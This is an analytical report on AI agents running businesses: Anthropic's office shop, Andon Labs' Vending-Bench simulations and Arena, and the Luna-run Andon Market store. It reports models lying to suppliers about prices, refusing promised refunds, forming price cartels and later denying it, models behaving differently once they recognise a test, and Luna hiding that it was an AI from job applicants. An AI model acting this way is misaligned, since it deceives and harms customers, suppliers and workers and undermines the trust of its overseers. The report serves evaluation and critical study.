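The difference is who notices the problem. An owner who pays for advice has already recognised a need to ask, chosen whom to ask and decided what the answer is worth. If the owner doesn't ask, the mistake goes ahead and the owner bears the loss. Buying advice is therefore part of running a business well, and an agent that does it deserves the credit. In the onion and wage cases, the agents had shown no sign of doubt before a colleague who happened to be reading Slack noticed the problem and volunteered the answer.

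Andon Labs' failed Happy Hour, with its $1 Cybertruck, is a partial exception. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance before it cancelled the orders, though it asked far too late and got the answer for free.

Purchase approval is harder to classify. Many companies require a second signature on spending, and that doesn't mean their managers are incompetent. An owner could hire someone to approve an agent's orders, count the wage as a cost and still have a good business. But the results would reflect the work of both the agent and the approver, so they wouldn't show business autonomy.

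Ordinary shops also get some help they didn't ask for, such as a regular customer mentioning that the milk has gone off or an inspector giving a warning before a fine. But few shops have a channel full of well-educated colleagues who read the manager's messages, know some law and want the experiment to go well. The first shop's instructions let Claudius ask Andon Labs questions for free. Anthropic doesn't describe either agent asking anyone whether the onion contract or the $10 wage was legal.

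## Simulated shops that add rivals and bankruptcy

In a simulated shop, no well-meaning colleague reads the agent's messages. In the instructions for *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of its vending simulation, Andon Labs tells the agent that its employer "will not provide any additional help or support". The designers can also add conditions the lunchroom lacked, such as a daily fee, dishonest suppliers, competing machines and a rule that closes the business when its money runs out. They can run the same year many times, but they have to invent the customers.

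### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) described the original version shortly before Claudius took over the fridge. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It searched the web for wholesalers and ordered by email. A second agent, which stood in for a human worker, stocked the machine, collected the cash and set prices on the first agent's instructions. A run lasted 2,000 messages unless the first agent couldn't pay the fee for 10 days in a row, which counted as bankruptcy and ended the run. Each model had five runs.

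The threat of bankruptcy was mild, because an agent that never sold anything could pay its fees for 250 days with $500.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each firm. It also set three numbers for every product: a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Before adjustments for the weather, the day, the season and the range of products, daily sales were roughly

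sales = B × (1 + ε × (p − p₀) / p₀)

where B is the usual sales, ε the elasticity, p the agent's price and p₀ the reference price. With invented values of 10 cans a day at $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, a price of $2.40 is 20% above the reference and cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The three numbers stayed fixed for the whole run, so an agent could learn them by trying a few prices. This is the ordinary vending work that Slack requests had largely replaced in the office.

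The scores are now of historical interest, since all of these models are long out of date.

| | Average final net worth | Lowest run | Average units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| One human | $844.05 | (one run only) | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

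The averages don't show how much the runs differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average but increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and it sold nothing in at least one. The human baseline was one person who worked for five hours and hadn't seen the task before. That is more of a human comparison than the office shop had, but one run can't show how much people's results vary. Backlund and Petersson expected human results to vary much less than the models' did, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

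Net worth also made the agents look more successful than they were, because it counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. In its most successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods instead of using what was already in storage. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, a $5 fee ended every run before day 100, about as long as the starting balance would last without any sales. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. If other agents behave this way, subtracting rent from the office shop's profit isn't enough to correct for its free space. However, GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and each setting had only five runs.

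### How the early runs fell apart

Most failures started when the agent took the delivery date from a supplier's email and assumed that the goods were in storage by that morning. It told its helper to stock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have checked again in the evening. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI about a financial crime. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier ever shorter deadlines, down to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.

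The office shop had the same weakness. Claudius handled many single tasks well but was inconsistent over weeks. For example, it brought back discounts it had dropped and claimed for a day to be human. Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents fail because their memory fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, but their collapses usually seemed to start with one misread event.

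Newer models are steadier, at least in simulation. According to Andon Labs, the top performers on Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a consistent rate throughout the simulated year and show no sign of decline.

### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It keeps the same starting balance and daily fee as before, but Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted wholesaler can go out of business, and customers may demand expensive refunds at any time. The simulation therefore tests supplier-management skills that people used on Claudius's behalf in the office. One older model, GPT-5.1, paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, according to Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism's *AIs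 Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models, of which GPT-6 Sol came closest to Astra with $14,428. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also lists results, but takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't an independent check.

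Andon Labs also published what the models cost to run, which the office shop's accounts leave out. A simulated year cost $810 in fees to the developer with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, or about $200 and $26 a quarter. By the earlier estimate, the office shop had $477 left from part of a quarter's sales to cover labour, AI use and several other costs, so the choice of model could matter considerably to a shop that small. An office agent would probably cost more than a simulated one because it also chats with customers on Slack.

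Simulated runs are cheap enough to repeat, so researchers can measure how often an agent fails without help. Andon Labs gave each of the three newer models six solo runs. Even if a model survived all six, the upper limit on its yearly risk of failure, at 95% confidence, would be about 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). A hundred runs without a bankruptcy would lower that limit to 3% and cost about $10,400 with GPT-6 Sol, while the office shop would need a century to produce the same record.

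### What rivals do to the balance

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each is scored only on its own balance. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran each machine, because they used human pseudonyms.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
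| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |

The first three models competed against one another in September. The other two competed in July, along with Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some press reports confuse the solo and competitive tests. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* present $11,182 as what Opus 5 earned against competitors, but that is its average when it had none.

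Every model in the table earned less with rivals, so a balance earned without them overstates what the same agent would make in a market with competitors. Rivals can also change the ranking. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a shop without rivals and slightly worse when they competed, although the gap without rivals was small compared with the variation between runs.

The simulated competition may be gentler than a real price war. The three September machines ended with $26,554 between them, far more than any one of those models earned alone, so the location apparently had more demand than a single machine had been serving. Two cafés competing for the same regulars may not have extra demand to share.

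### Refunds, false quotes and cartels

Claudius gave too much away. Several later models did the opposite when a bank balance was the only goal.

Radio Royal reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model that didn't pay a refund it had promised, congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". Later models also avoided refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 refused refunds and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

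Some models gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told a supplier that other distributors were offering cans at $0.70 to $1.00. Andon Labs says the model made up those offers. In a solo run on Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a can of soda. It was paying $1.35, having asked for a discount to $1.00 and failed to get it. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Because models also misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

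Price coordination needs rivals, so it appears only in the Arena. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so, Futurism reports. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%.

| Model | False claims to suppliers | Price coordination in the Arena | Average solo balance |
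| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Formed a cartel | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | Yes, but less than earlier models | Below $7,343 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, and started it | Below $7,343 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | In all six games | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | None; rejected it about thirty times | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | None | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | None | $10,537 |

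The two rows without an exact balance are for models outside the top ten on Andon Labs' September leaderboard. The findings on their conduct come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Agents have a reason both to form cartels and to break them. Suppose three agents each sell 10 bottles of water a day at $3, and each bottle costs them $1. Each agent earns $20 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and draws five customers from each rival, it sells 20 bottles and earns $30, while the others earn $10 each. If all three then charge $2.50, each earns $15. Together they earn the most if all of them keep to $3, but each can gain for a while by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July when it undercut its own minimum price.

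*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also reports this conduct, in a separate simulated market with three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models, and eight rounds per game. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors and enforce them. The three models in Andon Labs' September games could also email one another, but none of them colluded.

### Whether ruthlessness pays

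Petersson has said that the more ruthless models earned more in tests, and for part of 2026 the results fitted this well. Opus 4.6 set a record while lying and avoiding refunds, and Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor but made less money.

The pattern has since weakened. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Fable 5 lied and started a cartel but isn't in the top ten. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol and earned almost $4,000 less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs separately found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

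Comparing models can't show how much the lies earned, because the models also differ in skill. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on another vending simulation, makes the general point that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed. A rough estimate is possible for some tactics. If Opus 4.6 saved $400 by avoiding refunds, that was about 5% of the $7,500 it made. A false quote could save more. At 100 cans a week, paying $1.00 a can instead of $1.35 saves about $1,800 a year. But the lie earned nothing if the supplier would have accepted $1.00 anyway, which it might have done if Opus 5.5 had simply asked. Andon Labs could find out by replaying the negotiation with an honest email.

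The simulation may also reward ruthlessness more than a real market would. Andon Labs lists the day, season, weather and price among the factors that determine sales, but not how the shop has treated its customers. If reputation has no effect, refusing a $3 refund adds $3 to the score. In a real shop, a customer who spends $5 a week at a 40% margin brings in $2 of profit a week, so the refusal loses money if that customer stays away for two weeks. The score also includes no fines for price fixing between competitors, which is a crime in the United States.

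### Generous in the office, unscrupulous in the Arena

The Arena results show that AI agents aren't always generous, though the office shop alone might suggest that they are too kind to run a business. An owner who guards only against giveaways could miss an agent that cheats customers and suppliers.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The office and the Arena used different models, and the newer ones had more training that rewards successful outcomes. The profit goal alone doesn't explain the difference, since Claudius was also supposed to make a profit. However, Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, and it replaces friendly colleagues with simulated strangers. Training by a single developer doesn't guarantee consistent conduct either. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only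 days before reports of its collusion appeared. Both findings can be true if the model rarely deceives in ordinary use but often does so when competing for money.

A fair test would run the same model in both a lunchroom shop and the simulation. If Opus 5 gave away stock in the lunchroom but withheld refunds in the simulation, the setting would be responsible for the difference. If it was equally tough in both, the change since Claudius would probably be due to the model.

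### When the agent knows it is a test

Nobody loses money when an agent lies to a simulated supplier, so an agent that recognises the simulation may behave worse than it would in a real shop, much as a person might rob a bank in a video game. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models recognised they were in a simulation. One of Andon Labs' founders answered that the video game comparison is limited, because it's less clear that models reliably tell a simulation from reality in a way that restrains them. That is a good reason to take the lies seriously, but it doesn't show how often the same model would lie to a real wholesaler.

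Recognising the test can also lower the score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026) relayed a post in which Andon Labs said Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including the three numbers behind each product's sales. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, and it suspected its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th, though it might well have run a real machine better.

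The simulation also supplies customers, whom most new businesses have to work to find. Its rules send them to the machine, much as Anthropic's staff already came to the lunchroom, so models in the Arena compete for people who are already there. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removes that help. Models start their own online businesses with real money, and no formula sends them buyers. The 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. However, starting a company from nothing is much harder than running a vending machine, and many human founders lose money at first.

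Andon Labs has been working on a compromise that ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* calls "digital clones". The company copies the state of a real business into a simulation and lets the agent continue from there, much as it replayed Luna's dismissal decision across several models. A clone starts from real stock, debts and messages, so it is harder to recognise as a test, and researchers can run it repeatedly. It is most useful for single decisions, because over a simulated month a program would again have to determine what customers buy and whether they come back.

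## A public store with rent, staff and passing shoppers

The AI agent Luna has run Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, since April 2026. Its customers are real people rather than ones simulated by a program. The shop is in Cow Hollow, an upscale district where another boutique selling games and tote bags would be "pretty unremarkable", according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). People can walk past it, buy something similar down the street or order the same thing online. The store therefore comes closest to directly testing whether the office results carry over to an ordinary business.

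### What Andon Labs set up

According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an AI agent, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The company told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the concept, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. It initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Andon Labs planned to try newer models as they came out. Luna monitors the store through security cameras and talks to its staff on Slack.

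The AI hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that neither worker's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone.

| | Office shop | Andon Market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | The host company's staff | Anyone who comes in |
| Rival sellers | None, apart from a free fridge | Other boutiques and online retailers |
| Space | Free | $7,500 a month |
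| Purchases | A person makes them | Luna has a card |
| Employees | None | Two, whom Luna schedules |
| Permits and employment law | Little contact | Andon Labs handles them |
| Serious mistakes | Colleagues and Andon Labs step in | Andon Labs steps in |
| Losses | The organisations behind the experiment bear them | Andon Labs bears them |
| Publicity | Mostly word of mouth in one office | National press |

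The store removes the two conditions that helped the office agent most, captive customers and no rivals, but keeps most of the legal protection. Andon Labs obtained the permits, and its people sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it, etailment reports. Claudius had shown the same weakness when it offered a guard less than the minimum wage, but nobody took that job, whereas at Andon Market the problem affected people who were working there.

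Publicity gives Andon Market an advantage that few new shops have. The shop advertises on its website that it was on the front page of The New York Times. The site also calls Luna the owner, although Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. In an early post on the site, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that some people came only out of curiosity about the AI, and that quality would have to bring them back.

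### From "making a profit" to $61,186

The first statements about the store's finances conflict. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna said in April it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. On 22 April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quoted a founder as saying that Luna was already making a profit. At almost the same time, Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000.

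The founder may have meant that the store earned a margin on what it sold, while Bloomberg's figure included the cost of setting it up. A shop that has just paid for a mural and its first stock can earn a margin on its sales and still be at a loss overall. Only Bloomberg's figure shows whether the store has made money.

| When (2026) | Reported figure |
| --- | --- |
| April | About $13,000 lost so far |
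| May | Luna's estimate of $14,300 in monthly costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in monthly revenue |
| August | $61,186 left of the $100,000 |
| After about five months | About $20,000 in revenue since opening, and about $20,000 in AI costs |

The August balance is from Time, as reported in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, and the last row is from etailment.

Revenue of $20,000 over five months averages $4,000 a month, well below Luna's estimate in May. The estimate may have been too high, or curiosity may have faded. If the store took $7,000 in each of its first two months, it averaged only about $2,000 a month over the next three. Andon Labs could tell which explanation is right from monthly sales figures, and could also count repeat customers.

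### What the $100,000 paid for

Whether the balance measures the store's losses depends on which bills Luna paid from it. News accounts tend to mention both the lease and the $100,000 budget without making clear whether the rent came out of that budget. The budget was clearly not meant to cover the whole three-year lease, which comes to $270,000 at $7,500 a month.

According to the published figures, the balance fell by $38,814 while the store took in about $20,000, so about $58,800 went out. Five months' rent is $37,500. Two full-time workers at San Francisco's minimum wage, $19.18 an hour until July, would cost about $33,000 over the same period before payroll taxes. Rent and wages together would come to more than $70,000, which exceeds the amount that went out even before counting stock, fittings or the AI.

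The two employees may have worked fewer hours than that. The store's website lists 56 opening hours a week. Paying one person at a time for only those hours would cost about $23,000. That would bring rent and wages to almost $61,000, still more than the total that left the account.

So Luna almost certainly didn't pay both the rent and the full wage bill out of the $100,000. Presumably Andon Labs covered at least part of one of them. It is also unclear whether the AI costs came out of the account. According to etailment, Andon Labs owes that money to Anthropic. If Luna did pay it from the $100,000, the rest would barely have covered the rent.

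The next table estimates the store's profit or loss over five months after all costs except the mural, fittings, insurance and tax. It assumes a 50% gross margin and two full-time workers on the minimum wage.

| Item | Five months |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $20,000 |
| Goods sold | −$10,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| Wages | −$33,200 |
| AI use | −$20,000 |
| Result | −$80,700 |

This estimated loss is about twice the fall in the balance. The real loss could be many thousands of dollars higher or lower, because nobody has published the store's margin or wage bill. Still, the "$60,000 left" repeated in most coverage probably makes the store look healthier than it is.

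### Why $500 a day would not be enough

A shop breaks even when its gross profit equals its fixed costs. If F stands for the fixed costs per month and m for the gross margin, the sales it needs are

S = F / m

At a 50% margin, the store would need $15,000 of sales a month just to cover its $7,500 rent. Its sales were about $4,000, and the gross profit on that would pay for roughly eight days' rent.

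| Costs to cover | Per month | Sales needed per month | Sales needed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | $7,500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Rent and two workers | $14,150 | $28,300 | $943 |
| Rent, two workers and AI | $18,150 | $36,300 | $1,210 |
| Sales achieved | | $4,000 | $133 |

If the average customer spent $25, the store was making about five sales a day. It would need 20 a day to cover the rent and 48 to cover everything in the table.

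In April, Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to bzh.life. That figure would be correct for a shop with a 50% margin and no costs except rent. It would also be roughly correct for a shop with Luna's estimated monthly costs of $14,300 if its goods cost nothing. Nobody has published Luna's calculation, so it may have used neither method. With either one, an agent that reached $500 a day would have believed it was breaking even while losing several thousand dollars a month.

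The $14,300 estimate has a similar problem. Rent is $7,500 of it, and the remaining $6,800 is about what two full-time workers cost at the minimum wage. That leaves almost nothing for the AI, which cost around $4,000 a month, as much as the store took in.

Andon Labs was paying more for Luna than the roughly $3,300 a month that a full-time worker earns at San Francisco's minimum wage, and a human worker can also open the door and hand over the goods. The AI also cost far more than it did in simulations. A simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, while Andon Market's AI use was running at about $48,000 a year. The two figures are for different models, and a store manager has far more to do, including checking cameras, phoning suppliers and answering staff. Some of the cost may also come from running the store as a research project. AI prices could fall, but even with free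 AI, the store would have needed seven times the sales it had.

### Candles, toilet covers and a $48 book

It is harder to say whether a better manager could have sold seven times as much. Luna could have opened any kind of shop that suited the premises, and it chose one that Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) likened to "any other boutique with mediocre home decor". The shelves held books, prints, games, artisan snacks, branded merchandise and many scented candles. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes an April visit with few customers and two employees who apparently had nothing to do.

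Some of the stock decisions were errors. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on sale, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, possibly because it chose from the first entries in a menu of locations. These mistakes got a lot of attention but probably cost little. In the office, a person placing the order might have asked what the covers were for, but at the store Luna had a card and could place the order itself.

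Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes' *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. etailment suggests that such mark-ups put customers off, and a shopper with a phone can find the normal price in seconds. Luna may have charged this much because of where it bought the book. An employee said that many of the store's products came from Amazon. If Luna paid about $25 for the book, it would have made nothing by selling it at $25, while $48 gave it a margin of 48%, close to what a shop needs. The price would then have been sensible given what Luna paid, and the mistake would have been paying that much. A bookseller with a trade account pays less than the cover price and can make money at $25.

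Finding and keeping trade suppliers is one of the skills the office shop didn't test. Luna made some progress with it. Thirteen days after the store opened, Luna wrote that it had arranged consignment deals with local artists, in which the store pays the maker only after an item sells. This is a good idea for a new store that can't predict demand, because unsold stock only takes up shelf space. Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life, which doesn't report the outcome. In May, Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at pricing and logistics. The book is only one product, so we can't tell from it whether he was wrong about the rest.

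One failed sale is documented in detail. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, visited in June and tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the store, but Luna was offline, and the employee wasn't authorised to take cash, cards or app payments. They then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Payment links failed, some messages went unanswered, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

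An employee with a card reader could have completed the sale in a minute. The office shop had an iPad checkout that worked without any action from Claudius, so the later, better-funded shop had the worse checkout design. Torous and Noorily were unusually patient because they were interested in the AI. Someone who only wanted a mug would have left, and the store would have had no record of the lost sale. The number of people who left this way matters much more to the store's prospects than the toilet covers do, but nobody knows what it is.

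### Hiring and scheduling

Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It reasonably turned down computer science students who were curious about the project because they had no retail experience. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one apologised for not being able to see Luna's face and said its camera was off, Luna explained that it had no face. It told Andon Labs that mentioning the AI in the job advertisement would confuse people and probably deter good candidates.

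The store's agent was probably right that saying it was an AI would deter some people, but that is a reason to tell them. An office agent never has to decide whether to disclose this, because everyone in the building already knows.

SFist (2026) reported that Luna got the store ready for its opening but didn't schedule anyone to work there. The Next Web reported that this mistake happened the day after the opening, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna later scheduled too few people for busy weekends, and changed this after discussing it with the team. *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (Barmann, 2026) also reported that the women on Luna's staff earned less than the men. The staff is too small for the pay gap to show how the agent treats women in general, but an independent employer would still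 have to justify the gap and could face a legal claim.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

The best-documented decision at Andon Market is Luna's choice to dismiss an employee, which Andon Labs announced in August 2026. According to the announcement, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Several news outlets presented this as the first time an AI had fired a human. Perrigo (2026) reported it for Time in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and The Indian Express relays what Time found in the store's management logs.

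The events ran in this order:

1. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna whether the store had basic rules for employees. It had none, and Luna wrote a full handbook immediately.
2. The handbook dropped out of the model's working memory. The employee went on arriving late for months.
3. An Andon Labs staff member prompted Luna to look up its own rules. Luna read them and recommended a formal warning.
4. The staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, that something seemed to go wrong on each of the employee's shifts, and that Luna should think about whether this was "really the right fit".
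5. Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson admitted to Time that the message in the fourth step was "a leading question". Human prompts therefore came before the rules, their rediscovery and the change from a warning to a dismissal. A person who had already made up their mind got an agent to agree, so the episode does not show business autonomy and is hardly evidence that an AI fired anyone.

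Luna's recommendation of a warning deserves more credit than it got, because as far as the agent could tell, the employee had never had one. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training, while etailment counts 27 late arrivals with no warning. Luna may have sent friendly reminders that one outlet counted as warnings and the other didn't. People had also been doing part of Luna's job as manager through offline conversations, without telling it. A human manager in that position would also have looked slow.

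The months of inaction are harder to defend. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will, on average, be late for the third time by about the fourth shift. Luna had cameras in the store and kept its own records, so it could have noticed within the first week or two. It once replied to an employee who was running late that anyone waiting outside would survive for a few minutes. Petersson said that a human boss would have fired the person much sooner, and another employee told Time the same.

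Luna was lenient with the employee and then gave in to the Andon Labs staff member. This fits the explanation that models with assistant training treat the wishes of whoever is talking to them as the task. If so, the same tendency can make an agent either lenient or harsh. An owner who wanted to dismiss someone for a bad reason could also have asked a leading question. Andon Labs said it would have stopped an illegal or unethical dismissal, but the pressure here came from Andon Labs.

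Andon Labs wrote that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and that most models would have done the same. The company replayed the scenario on seven models, but what this measured depends on where the replay began. If each model received the staff member's leading message, their agreement shows only that most models follow a strong hint. To find out whether newer models would manage people better, Andon Labs would have to start each one on the day of the third late arrival, give it no hints, and count the shifts until it acted, repeating the test many times for each model.

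### Did lax management cost the store money?

Petersson told Time that Luna's approach to management and its business decisions had both contributed to the store's losses. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incidents monitor, goes further and attributes significant financial harm directly to the AI's decisions.

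The late arrivals can't have contributed much to the fall in the balance. At $4,000 a month and 56 hours a week, the store took about $16 per opening hour, less than the minimum wage for its staff. At that rate, the 91-minute delay in July cost $25 in sales, or about $12 in gross profit. If all 27 late arrivals counted by etailment had been as long, the lost gross profit would total less than $350, under 1% of the fall in the balance.

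An agent's tolerance of late opening would matter far more in a busy shop. A shop with sales of $1,210 a day, enough to cover all the costs in the table, would lose around $230 in sales by opening 91 minutes late. Andon Market had so few customers that bad timekeeping could hardly hurt it. Its losses came mostly from the gap between its rent and its sales. Luna's choice of concept, stock and prices helped to create that gap, but Andon Labs had signed the lease before Luna chose anything.

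### A marketing tool or an experiment

Jay Barmann of the local news site SFist doubts that the store is meant to succeed. In April he suggested that media attention might be most of what Andon Labs wanted. In August he called it a store with no clear purpose except to market the startup behind it, and admitted that his own coverage was helping with that (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

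The founders say they are not after retail profits, and SFist reported at the opening that neither expected the store to make much money. Backlund told Observer that AI isn't measured enough, and that he and Petersson want to use what goes wrong to build better tests. Petersson has said that the parts of the business an agent can't run are useful because they show how far away full automation is.

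The store loses money, but its failures can be worth knowing about even if each happens only once. Before it opened, few people would have predicted that an agent would forget its own handbook, or that nobody would be able to sell a mug while the agent was offline. Owners who plan to use an agent can now check for both problems without a control group.

The public store is a weaker answer to complaints about method. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the project as being positioned as "a controlled experiment in autonomous retail", but it has no control. There is one store, in a location Andon Labs picked, run by a series of models with no human manager to compare them with. Andon Labs intervenes when it sees fit and has not published a log of its interventions. With this design, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to Luna,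 how often an agent makes a given mistake, or whether Opus 4.8 ran the shop better than Sonnet 4.6.

Backlund said he and Petersson, the founders, also want the store to show that the agents are "actually quite capable", which people miss if they look only at the failures. Hiring two people, fitting out a shop and getting it open are real achievements for an agent, and the office shop tested none of them. But a new shop that opens on time and takes in $133 a day is not a capable business by ordinary standards, so the claim that agents are capable has to rest on individual tasks.

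Barmann's suspicion and the founders' reply can both be true. Andon Labs sells its expertise in running agents, and a front-page story about its shop may be worth more to it than $80,000. The failures are still real, but the company has a reason to prefer striking incidents to the dull ones an owner would most need to know about. A full ledger showing each bill, who paid it and each time a person stepped in would address the critics' doubts better than another anecdote.

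As with the office fridge, a human shopkeeper could alternate with Luna, but in two-month turns. Leftover stock and seasonal changes in demand would make the comparison less reliable, but if the human also sold $4,000 a month, most of the blame for the weak sales would not be Luna's.

### New shops that people run

Human shopkeepers often lose money at first too. Official American statistics have shown for many years that roughly one in five new businesses close within the first year and about half close within five. Many of the survivors took a year or more to make a profit. Five months of losses alone would therefore not set Luna apart from a human beginner.

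The store's balance fell by about $7,800 a month, so its initial $100,000 would last about 13 months at that rate. The full-cost estimate puts the loss at $80,700 over five months. At that rate, an independent owner starting with $100,000 would run out of money in just over six months. The store would then be among the roughly one-fifth of new businesses that fail in their first year, unless its sales rose steeply or its owner put in more money.

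Andon Market will probably outlast many of them anyway, because Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for the full three years of the lease. If the store is still open in 2029, it will be only because Andon Labs chose to keep paying for it. An ordinary owner has to close when the savings run out or the landlord evicts them, so survival is a rough sign of competence among human-run shops.

The store's sales are a better guide because no subsidy from Andon Labs directly increases them. They were low despite national publicity. This is fairly strong evidence that this series of models, with this concept and location, could not attract enough customers to pay the rent. Luna could still change the concept, and a more capable model may do so. The first sign of improvement would be sales that stay above $500 a day for several months after journalists stop visiting.

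## A café with food permits, labour rules and perishable stock

Andon Market can keep an unsold candle until next month, but a café has to sell its bread before it goes stale. A café also has to satisfy the food authorities and employ people to prepare what it sells. Andon Labs took on these demands with Andon Café in Stockholm, which an AI agent called Mona has run since 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

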